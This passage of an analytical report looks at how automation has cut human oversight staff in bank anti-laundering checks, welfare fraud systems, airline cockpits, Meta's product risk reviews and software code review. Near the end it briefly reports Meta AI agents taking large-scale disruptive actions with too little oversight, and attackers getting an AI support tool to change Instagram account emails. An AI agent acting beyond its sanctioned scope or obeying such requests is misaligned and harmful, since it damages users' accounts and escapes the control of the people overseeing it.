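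Lighter checks are another cause, because a bank that stops reviewing low-risk customers every year needs fewer reviewers whether or not it has any software. DNB has said since 2022 that banks should match their checks to the risk, and it told the auditors that its own strictness may have led banks to check people who posed little risk. In the parliamentary answers by van Dijk, Straatman and Heinen (2026), the finance minister, Eelco Heinen, said that banks decide their own staffing and that asking low-risk customers fewer unnecessary questions could reduce banks' costs, but he did not mention AI.

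A change in EU law could raise or lower staffing. From July 2027, Dutch banks will have to report "suspicious" transactions instead of "unusual" ones, as banks in most EU countries already do. They will probably file fewer reports, but each remaining case may take longer, because the Netherlands had chosen the lower "unusual" standard so that banks could investigate less deeply before reporting.

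AI is therefore one of several causes, and it probably matters more to the plan for 2028 than it did to the jobs lost by the end of 2025. Banks also have an obvious financial motive to cut. Van der Molen called the current approach a "negative business case", because banks spent €1.4 billion while the authorities seized only about €400 million in criminal assets in 2024. This comparison leaves out any laundering that the checks deter, and the auditors say deterrence is hard to prove or disprove. But it suggests that banks see the checks purely as a cost.

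### Who would notice worse checking?

DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million in July 2026 for shallow reviews of high-risk customers. According to DNB (2026), the bank relied heavily on customers' own explanations without checking them properly, and often closed investigations when essential information was missing. It also did not look closely enough at warning signs such as large cash withdrawals and possible evasion of sanctions against Russia.

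These failures date from September 2023 to September 2024, so the cuts announced in 2025 can't have caused them, and DNB blamed neither AI nor a lack of staff. They are still relevant because they happened when Dutch banks had more people on this work than they now want. DNB also fined the online bank bunq for failing to follow up properly on warning signs in four customer files (*Fine for bunq bv for insufficient customer due diligence*, 2025). In both cases the weak point was the time and judgement that went into difficult files, which are the ones left over when software handles the easy alerts. If ABN AMRO's AI saves time on routine customers, there is a good case for spending some of that time on those files.

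The fine is too small to give the bank much reason to do so. The €8.5 million would cover about 79 investigator jobs for one year, at €108,000 each. The settlements of 2018 and 2021 were far larger and probably do more to keep managers cautious.

A regulator would also have trouble spotting a decline early. DNB had the equivalent of 19 full-time staff supervising banks' money-laundering checks in 2024, and its internal plan for 2025 listed 11 investigations it lacked the capacity to carry out. The FIU had 64 staff to handle half a million reports from banks, along with those from other institutions. It didn't know which reports nobody had looked at, and neither DNB nor the FIU assessed the reports' quality. If a bank halved its time per case but kept filing as many reports as before, the two bodies might not notice.

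Fewer checks would also have benefits. The audit office found that mosques and migrant churches had much more trouble with banks' checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did, and it saw signs of discrimination. A model that removed false alerts about such customers would spare them a lot of questions, but one trained on the banks' past decisions could keep singling them out.

### TD Bank's flat budget

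After underfunding these checks, the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion.

US prosecutors said that executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which barred budgets from rising year to year even as the bank's profits and risks grew. The limit also applied to money-laundering controls. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went through without automated monitoring. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

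TD kept its costs down without using AI. It left most transactions out of its monitoring system, so they never became alerts that investigators had to clear. Investigators can keep up with their alerts in this situation even though the bank never checks most of its transactions. Judging whether a smaller department is still adequate therefore requires knowing what share of payments the software examines, as well as how quickly staff clear the alerts.

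TD's penalty was also about 300 times ABN AMRO's fine. A bank that expected to pay that much would think harder before cutting investigators, but only if it believed that somebody would eventually find the failures, and TD's failures went on for years.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Public agencies have automated fraud checks too, and two of the worst results came from software much simpler than modern AI. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a rule-based system that compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the figures didn't match. The system could automatically find claimants guilty of fraud if they didn't reply in time, sometimes because the message had gone to an online account they no longer used. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

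The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, or about 21,000 false accusations in under two years. In cases where staff had played some part, 44% of the findings were wrong, which is still a very high error rate for a process involving people. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped.

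The agency laid off about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced MiDAS. The new system was one reason it could manage with fewer staff, but the work would have shrunk anyway because unemployment claims were falling as the economy recovered from the recession. The layoffs left far fewer people to answer claimants who wanted to dispute a finding.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, removed human checks from welfare-debt investigations. The government already compared the income people reported when claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, an officer investigated and could ask employers for payslips. Under the new scheme, software divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that, unless the person could show it was wrong.

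Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the software would wrongly flag them for hiding income while on benefits. An officer with the payslips would have quickly seen that the average, though calculated correctly, didn't show when the person had earned the money.

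Without officers to investigate each case, the Australian government could go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Working this way, it demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people who did not owe it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been unlawful. People on low incomes now had to do much of the checking themselves, by looking for payslips that were sometimes years old.

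Large language models are far better than either system at reading a payslip or a claimant's explanation, so these error rates can't be used to predict those of modern AI. The order of events is still relevant. In both places, officials let software issue accusations in bulk before anyone had measured how often it was wrong, and they had reduced the human checking that would have revealed the error rate.

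### A driver-verification team that went from 20 people to 5

A company that sells this kind of software reports the largest proportional cut. Kozak's *How AI Cut Our Driver Verification Team from 20 to 5* describes an unnamed transport platform that had 20 people checking drivers' documents when drivers joined and periodically afterwards. After Kozak's company redesigned the process, software sorted the records into those that looked safe, had clear problems or needed a closer look. Five reviewers remained to handle contradictory or suspicious records and sensitive decisions.

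If the number of records stayed the same, the average record now gets a quarter of the human time it used to. The exceptions presumably take longer than the rest, and if they take twice as long as the average record did before, people see only one record in eight. Kozak says human control remains "intact where it matters", but gives no error rate from before or after and doesn't mention what happened to the other 15 people.

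The article opens with a statement that it isn't product marketing, but it ends with an invitation for readers to get in touch about their own review teams. The cut from 20 reviewers to five is believable, because checking whether a licence has expired is easy to automate. We don't know whether the five catch as many unfit drivers as the 20 did.

### The US tax authority

At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, the staff left first. The agency had about 102,000 employees at the start of 2025 and fewer than 76,000 by the middle of the year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS. It lost nearly a third of its revenue agents, who audit tax returns, in the first few months of the year.

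They left because the new administration wanted a smaller federal workforce. It dismissed recent hires and offered other employees pay to resign, methods poorly suited to selecting the people whose work software can do. In May 2025, after many of the staff had gone, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented AI as a way to cope with the loss. He told Congress that better technology and the AI boom could help the agency collect taxes.

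Tax audits also pay for themselves, since auditors of wealthy taxpayers typically bring in much more than they cost. An employer trying to maximise its income would have used any time AI saved to audit more returns, but the IRS reduced its audit staff before AI had saved that time.

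## How did cockpit automation change the size of the crew?

A regulator has to approve the minimum cockpit crew for each type of airliner before it carries passengers, so an airline can't cut its crews first and automate afterwards. The IRS, by contrast, lost auditors before it turned to software. On long flights, the number of people working in the cockpit fell from as many as five in the 1940s to two by the end of the 1980s. Manufacturers now want to go below two, but so far no regulator of large airliners has agreed.

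### From five people to two

Airliner crews grew before they shrank. According to *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981), most American airliners had a single pilot in 1931, and copilots became usual from 1933. Pan American began carrying a mechanic to make repairs in the air or at remote airfields, and by 1935 its flying boats had a flight engineer with a separate work station. Ocean flights also needed a radio operator and a navigator.

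| Crew member | Main work | What took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanging messages with the ground, often in Morse code | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves |
| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements |
| Flight engineer | Watching and adjusting the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Automatic controls and warnings, with simpler panels within the pilots' reach |

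The flight engineer was the hardest of the three to replace. Much of the job was watching for problems, and the engineer was also a third person who might notice a pilot's mistake.

In 1948 US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began judging each design by how much work it gave the crew. It approved the DC-9 for a cockpit crew of two that year and did the same for the Boeing 737 in 1967.

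Many airlines still flew the 737 with three crew members because their pilots' contracts required it. United did so until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two because it flew in good weather and light traffic, but endorsed three for other American 737 operators. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company removed the third crew member, and a presidential board settled the dispute in the company's favour two years later. However, *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, says Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy, which is hard to reconcile with the 1967 approval.

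The same aircraft, with much the same automation, flew with two cockpit crew members at one airline and three at another. The equipment made it possible to cut the third job, but bargaining determined when airlines cut it.

### The 1981 task force

The dispute became critical in August 1980, when the FAA approved a two-person crew for the DC-9-80, a larger, more automated DC-9. ALPA objected, and the Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that a deal with the union averted a walkout in March 1981. President Reagan then appointed a three-member task force with 120 days to do its work: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

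The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and the flight engineers' union argued that two pilots could be overloaded when several things happened at once. A third person, they said, could share the work, look out for other aircraft and help if a pilot collapsed. The unions also thought the new automation was less reliable than its makers claimed. On the planned Boeing 757 and 767, they expected the engineer's duties to pass largely to the pilots. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of those duties. They said a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the pilots, and couldn't see much from the engineer's seat.

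McLucas and colleagues found that pilots who were used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots who were used to two-person crews saw no difference in safety. McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that one side cared only about jobs and the other only about profit.

Their main evidence was a count of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

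| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from passengers and crew injured by turbulence on Boeing 747s. Crews of three did better in the last row, but mainly because their flights were about twice as long. Most accidents happen near airports, so the task force thought departures were the better basis for comparison. The fairest test was its comparison of 737s flown by two people with 737s flown by three, which found no significant difference.

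Small choices about which accidents to count could change the comparison between two-person and three-person crews. An FAA study had found significantly fewer accidents with two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's own criteria for excluding irrelevant accidents more consistently, it removed another 50, and the two-person rate became slightly higher than the three-person rate.

### Did the third person catch errors?

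In one study of approach and landing accidents, 12 of the flights had a third crew member, who warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 cases. The study covered only flights that ended in an accident, so it left out any flight where a flight engineer's warning prevented one. The figure may therefore understate how often third crew members caught deviations.

Voluntary incident reports gave the unions some support. Two-person crews reported significantly more deviations from their assigned altitude than three-person crews did. In near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to take evasive action, the third person saw it first 37% of the time. That is about the rate expected if all three were equally likely to see it first, even though the third seat had a poor view. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and the difference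 in altitude errors wasn't matched by a difference in accidents.

It unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It judged two-person crews to be "at least as safe" as three-person crews because their records were statistically indistinguishable.

That goes further than the accident figures support. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for crews of two could have been from about half the rate for crews of three to nearly 40% above it. The task force's figures therefore can't rule out a 20% increase in accidents, the size of increase in interval cancers that the MASAI breast-screening trial had to rule out.

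The task force also had other grounds. Douglas, the manufacturer, had timed the tasks in each part of a flight to see whether two people could keep up, though it conceded that this left out mental effort. Pilots from Douglas and the FAA had also flown the aircraft on a mock airline schedule, with simulated equipment failures and the simulated collapse of a pilot. ALPA and the flight engineers wanted every new design tested with both crew sizes. The task force refused because it thought differences in pilots' training, experience and personalities would hide any effect of crew size. So in 1981 Douglas had to show only that two people were enough, not that they were as good as three.

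### What the later accident record can show

Two-pilot aircraft gradually took over. Under union pressure, Eastern Air Lines at first agreed to fly the 757 with three people in the cockpit, but the aircraft went into service with two. In 1989, the 747-400 brought two-pilot cockpits to the longest routes. Over the next few decades, the rate of fatal airline accidents fell several-fold.

This makes it very unlikely that removing the flight engineer caused a large rise in accidents, because somebody would have noticed if the accident rate had doubled. But the general improvement in safety, which had many other causes, could easily have hidden a rise of 10%. In June 1981, while the task force was finishing its work, the FAA chose the collision-warning system that airliners now carry. Engines, simulators and training in teamwork also improved. Nobody kept a group of new airliners with three-person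 crews for comparison.

The record also contains little evidence about going from two people to one. After the flight engineer left the cockpit, a second pilot could still check the first and take over in an emergency.

### Who sets the floor of two

Two sets of rules determine an airliner's minimum crew. The authority that certifies the design approves a minimum crew for that type of aircraft. Operating rules set a separate minimum for airlines, which applies even if the certificate allows a smaller crew. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. US airline rules also require at least two.

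Limits on working hours require airlines to add pilots on long flights, so that the crew can take turns resting. The 1981 task force accepted two-person crews for long routes only if airlines provided relief crews on flights longer than about eight hours.

The best evidence for having a second pilot comes from cases where the other pilot became unable to fly. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US figures for 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 such cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The contrast is probably too stark, because a charter pilot who felt ill but landed safely may never have entered the statistics, but the scheduled airlines' record is still remarkable.

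### One pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two ways of reducing the minimum number of pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would fly the take-off and landing together, but during the cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. Airlines could then operate long flights without relief pilots. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board.

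*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) presents a study commissioned by EASA and led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers listed what a normal crew of two does in a range of situations, from a routine call to air traffic control to a fire on board, and then asked what would be missing if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at fatigue, boredom and waking up. The other, in an A350 simulator, tested how a lone pilot coped with failures and emergencies. The pilot at the controls was alone for up to 150 minutes at a time.

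In an older experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice something was wrong when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a human colleague across the whole range of problems. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, the next check after a pilot collapsed at a random moment would be seven and a half minutes away on average. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

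In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. This also happens when two pilots are on duty, and many of those surveyed said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. With two pilots, however, the other one can usually notice.

People think less clearly just after waking, and earlier research suggests that this "sleep inertia" can last up to 35 minutes. If the resting pilot has to wait that long before taking over, a 150-minute break leaves less than two hours for sleep. An emergency may not allow that wait. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Most pilots in the A350 experiment had trouble keeping to the fixed recovery time,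 and several thought it unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waking up.

**Cross-checking.** A pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake was discovered only when the other pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together. This is a single case, but catching such errors is one reason to have a second pilot. Software can check some predictable tasks, such as whether a setting matches the flight plan. The study found nothing that could check a pilot's judgement in general.

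The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits.

Some of the results were better than the unions might have expected. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise, and the experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance. But it had few participants, and the resting pilot had already woken and returned to the cockpit less than three minutes before the fire started.

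Rutten and colleagues conclude that the study couldn't demonstrate a level of safety equal to that of two pilots. This doesn't show that flying with one is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were planning, so the researchers mostly assessed single-pilot flying with today's cockpits. The lack of clear evidence counted against the smaller crew in 2025, although it had counted in favour of one in 1981.

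The study also found that airlines would save little money under present rules. They would have to pay for new equipment and training, and they could save wages by dropping the relief pilots only if regulators made a second rule change, to the limits on working hours. The study found no sign that regulators planned to make that change.

### What would reopen the question

EASA accepted the result and says cockpit technology has to develop further before the agency looks at these ideas again. It describes a possible "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness, detect incapacity and protect against security threats. Airlines would first have to use this technology with two pilots on board, and data from those flights would have to show that it made flying safer.

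Capio S:t Göran hospital in Stockholm did something similar when it tested its AI alongside two radiologists before removing one of them. The hospital chose to run this test, whereas EASA would require it. A bank or a social network can dismiss half its reviewers based on a forecast, and nobody will ask it to show that the remaining half catch as many errors.

Pilots also have a personal stake in crew size that moderators and fraud investigators lack, because they are on board if a smaller crew makes a fatal mistake. McLucas and colleagues made a similar point about airline and aircraft-company executives, who fly as passengers with their families. A moderator who misses a threat, or a manager who cuts the moderation team, is rarely the person threatened. Investigators also try to establish why an airliner crashed, while most harmful posts and fraudulent payments that reviewers miss leave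 no trace.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot operations would need much more from the technology. The separate report by Rutten and colleagues considers several arrangements. A trained member of the cabin crew could act as a backup, but would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. An operator on the ground could support one aircraft throughout, which would save no staff. An operator who watched several aircraft and helped whichever was in trouble would save some staff, but this arrangement depends on a secure radio link and on no two aircraft needing help at once.

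If the only pilot collapses shortly after take-off, the aircraft has to detect this almost immediately, then fly itself to a suitable airport and land. So an airliner safe enough for one pilot would have to be nearly able to fly without one. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make the rare decision that the software couldn't. Attention tends to drift in that kind of job, and the workload could jump without warning.

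### Manufacturers, airlines and unions

Airbus's aims for one-pilot cruise, set out in a 2022 presentation, include managing drowsiness and incapacity, making failures easier to handle, and allowing a safe toilet break. In *Going It Alone* (Werfelman, 2018), an industry training expert called a single pilot with heavy automated support the "next logical step". Airlines, which argued for the smaller crew in 1981, would again save on wages. Their trade body, IATA, joined the EU study's consultation group, along with Airbus, Embraer, Dassault and two pilots' associations.

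The unions want to keep two pilots on every flight. ALPA stresses how much two people sitting side by side communicate without speaking, and how quickly one can take over from the other. A union white paper published by Cleared to Dream estimates that 99.9994% of in-flight malfunctions that pilots handle don't lead to an accident, and credits teams of at least two. But airliners always have at least two pilots, so the figure doesn't measure how many of those malfunctions one pilot could have handled. The International Transport Workers' Federation has since brought cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers into the campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

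The subject became so sensitive that the EU project almost entirely stopped publicising itself. The project gave up plans for a LinkedIn account, stayed away from conferences and stopped updating its website at EASA's request, according to Ferraiuolo's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025).

### The Cessna exemptions

Some older Cessna Citation business jets require two pilots, but in 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions that let trained pilots fly them alone. It withdrew this permission in September 2026. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cites safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' conditions.

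When the FAA granted the first exemption, it said no data specifically showed that flying similar Citations with one pilot was less safe. It also expected the exemption to produce data that would help it decide on a general rule. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, forty-two years later, the business aviation association NBAA and a group of Citation pilots want the FAA to publish the evidence behind its decision to end the exemptions.

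The decision applies to small jets, not airliners, but it shows how hard a crew cut can be to reverse once people have bought aircraft and planned their flying around it. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, was already supporting a search for alternatives. One option is a supplemental type certificate, which would approve single-pilot flying as a change to the aircraft's design instead of an exception to the rules.

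## What are AI and software companies doing with their own reviewers?

A software company can usually change how it checks its own products without outside approval, whereas an airline needs a regulator's permission to fly with a smaller crew. In 2025, Meta set out to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new products, and that October it cut more than 100 jobs in the department responsible for those reviews. Engineers at software companies also review each other's code, and this oversight seems to be weakening even where nobody has lost a job, because AI writes code faster than people can read it.

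### How Meta reviewed new products

Meta reviews changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for possible harms before releasing them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that until 2025 people did almost all of these reviews. They checked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or help misleading and toxic posts spread, and they had to approve every update before it went out.

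According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, privacy experts from different departments reviewed how a project would use people's data in 2024 and decided what had to change before launch. If teams disagreed about the risks, the dispute went to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive. A further, partly automated check confirmed that engineers had built the safeguards the experts asked for. Over 3,000 people at Meta worked mainly on privacy, though many of them were probably engineers and lawyers who didn't review projects.

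Meta isn't free to stop doing these reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the US, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data under a settlement since 2012. In 2019 Meta paid $5 billion for breaking that settlement and agreed to a stricter one, with independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta evidently thinks the stricter settlement allows software to do much of the reviewing.

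Meta has been doing more reviews. It reviewed an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month according to its *Investing in Privacy* (2024), and 1,400 according to Meta (2025). The later edition of its *Privacy progress update* gives 1,800, but that figure is for "risk review", a wider category that includes privacy review, so the new definition may account for some of the increase.

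### The plan to automate up to 90% of reviews

Under the new process, according to internal documents that NPR obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project, and in most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that raise new risks or on which the team wants a second opinion, but human review is no longer the default. At 1,400 reviews a month, automating 90% would leave 140 for people.

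Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits decisions no person has assessed. The documents show that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both can be true, since a project that affects young people can still be low-risk. But much of the judgement about which projects are low-risk has moved to the people who want to launch them.

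Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says in an update that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. Even so, a manager can see a late launch much more easily than a privacy risk that a team overlooked.

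The audits are also a weaker safeguard than the old reviews. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) describes people auditing the AI's decisions on low-risk updates "later". If that means after launch, an audit could come too late to stop a feature from exposing data, though it can still improve the next decision. Users in the EU may be better protected, because Meta said its Irish headquarters would keep making decisions about products and data there.

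There is a case for the new system. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated flagging could reduce duplicated effort, though it would need human checks. Michel Protti, who runs the programme as Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms just to start a review. He says the AI also scans code as engineers write it and can catch problems before testing. Under the old process, reviewers might have found these problems later or not at all.

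By March 2026 the AI was doing a first pass "in most cases", according to Protti, while experts were "double checking for accuracy". This could mean that experts check every decision, leaving none unreviewed, or that they check only a sample, which could leave close to 90% unreviewed. The stated goal of making manual work "the fallback — not the default" suggests sampling.

### The October 2025 job cuts

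Protti announced the cuts in a memo, telling staff that Meta had moved from manual reviews to a more automated process and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did", according to Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Meta confirmed the cuts. The memo gave no number, but The Week cites a New York Times report that more than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

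A hundred people is about 3% of the 3,000 who worked mainly on privacy, a small cut compared with the plan to automate up to 90% of reviews. If reviewers were a small part of the 3,000, which is possible, the cut to the review team was much deeper than 3%. The remaining reviews are also the hard ones, and somebody has to audit the automated ones.

This is better evidence that software replaced oversight staff than most layoff announcements provide. The memo names the work that the technology took over, and the cuts came about five months after the rollout of the new process was under way. Radical Compliance was sceptical that AI was responsible, because the known parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and suggested that Meta might just have tidied up its procedures after years of erratic hiring. Some of the automation seems to have been fairly ordinary, such as reusing decisions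 from past reviews of similar projects. But the documents NPR saw describe AI-driven decisions, and Protti has since said that AI is at the core of the programme.

Saving on salaries was probably not Meta's main motive for cutting reviewers. Even if each of 100 reviewers cost $500,000 a year, which is a generous guess, cutting them would save $50 million a year. Meta's annual profit is $68 billion, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering. The Week mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down product development. Because each review delays a launch, such a company has a reason to cut reviewers even if their wages hardly matter. Hiring more reviewers could also shorten the delays, but Meta cut them instead.

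### Project OT

In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior managers planned a much larger change called Project OT (Organisation Transformation). Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), made the plan public. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee the agents. Many of the employees who stayed would therefore have become oversight staff, whatever their job titles.

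Meta executives explored scenarios that cut many teams by as much as 60%. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that "pods" of three to five people would replace teams of 10 to 20, and that at least 11 units had adopted this structure by June. Meta confirmed that the project existed, but said that it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce and that moving people to other work was always an option. It wouldn't name the units in the most drastic scenarios, so it is unclear whether any were review teams.

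The plan had two waves of cuts, in May and November. On 19 May, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta went ahead with the first the next day, the 10% layoff that also reached its integrity teams. The employees Meta transferred that week went into AI work. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, notes that Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind.

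It is less clear that AI replaced these people than that it replaced the risk reviewers. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* quotes a memo saying the cuts would "offset the other investments we're making", which suggests Meta needed the money. But the head of personnel also promised "smaller teams" that would be more productive, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026), and Project OT was based on the assumption that AI would make such teams possible.

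Some teams shrank a great deal even without the second wave. Gergely reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work, including people with critical knowledge of their systems, and that some teams that shrank by 30–40% struggled to cope. Gergely also points out that a team needs at least six engineers for a healthy on-call rota, in which people take turns responding when something breaks. A pod of three to five might build a product with AI but be too small to monitor it properly.

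### More code and more incidents

Reuters obtained internal figures on what happened to Meta's output as its engineers used more AI.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving incidents | +70% |

Incidents rose much less than code changes did, so the number of incidents per code change fell by about 56%. The number of incidents per change that reached users stayed about the same. These comparisons are rough because the incidents may have come from parts of the company that the code figure doesn't cover. But they suggest that the average AI-assisted change was no more dangerous than an older one, and that incidents rose because there were more changes.

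Each incident took about 21% longer to resolve. In a unit that lost 30% of its engineers, those who remained would have spent about 2.4 times as long on incidents as before, if the unit's incidents grew at the same rate as the company's.

The first signs of trouble came before the layoffs, so the layoffs can't explain them. Infrastructure teams were warning about reliability in March, according to TechSpot, and a post in April said that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, after the layoffs, hackers used Meta's AI customer support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts. Gergely says they only had to ask the tool to change an account's email address.

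Meta declined to comment on the incident figures. In July Zuckerberg told staff that AI agents hadn't improved as fast as expected but probably would within three to six months, or by January 2027. The promise of no more company-wide layoffs covered only 2026, so Meta could soon return to some version of the plan.

### Why AI adds to the work of reviewing code

At most software companies, engineers review each other's code, and there is no separate staff of reviewers. An engineer proposes a change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it's merged into the product. A company that cuts engineers therefore also loses reviewers, but job titles and headcount figures won't show this.

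*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An AI agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. These agents add to the reviewers' queue, whereas moderation software on a social network removes posts from the moderators' queue.

Suppose ten engineers each spend five hours a week reviewing code, and the team produces 100 changes a week. The table shows what happens if the number of changes rises by 220%, as it did at Meta, and if three engineers leave.

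| Situation | Engineers | Changes a week | Review minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Three engineers leave | 7 | 100 | 21 |
| Changes rise by 220% | 10 | 320 | 9.4 |
| Both | 7 | 320 | 6.6 |

The extra code reduces the review time per change far more than losing three engineers does. To keep giving each change 30 minutes, the original ten engineers would have to review for 16 hours a week instead of five. They might have some of that time, since they now write less code themselves. If they don't, they will read faster or leave some changes unread, even though the company's headcount stays the same.

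Each change may also take longer to review than before. A person who writes code can explain what they were trying to do and which alternatives they rejected. Agents often produce similar reasoning, but Osmani says it usually disappears once the code is finished, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change from the code itself. One developer described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani thinks better tools can fix much of this by attaching the agent's reasoning to the change.

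AI-assisted code may also contain more mistakes. The software company CodeRabbit compared 320 code changes written with AI with 150 written only by people, and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI group. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it benefits if people worry about AI's mistakes.

### Changes that nobody reviewed

The largest measurement Osmani cites comes from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams went from low to high use of AI. In its March 2026 data, changes merged without review rose 31.3%, and the median review took 441.5% longer. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. Osmani argues that reviewers couldn't keep up and unread code became normal without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

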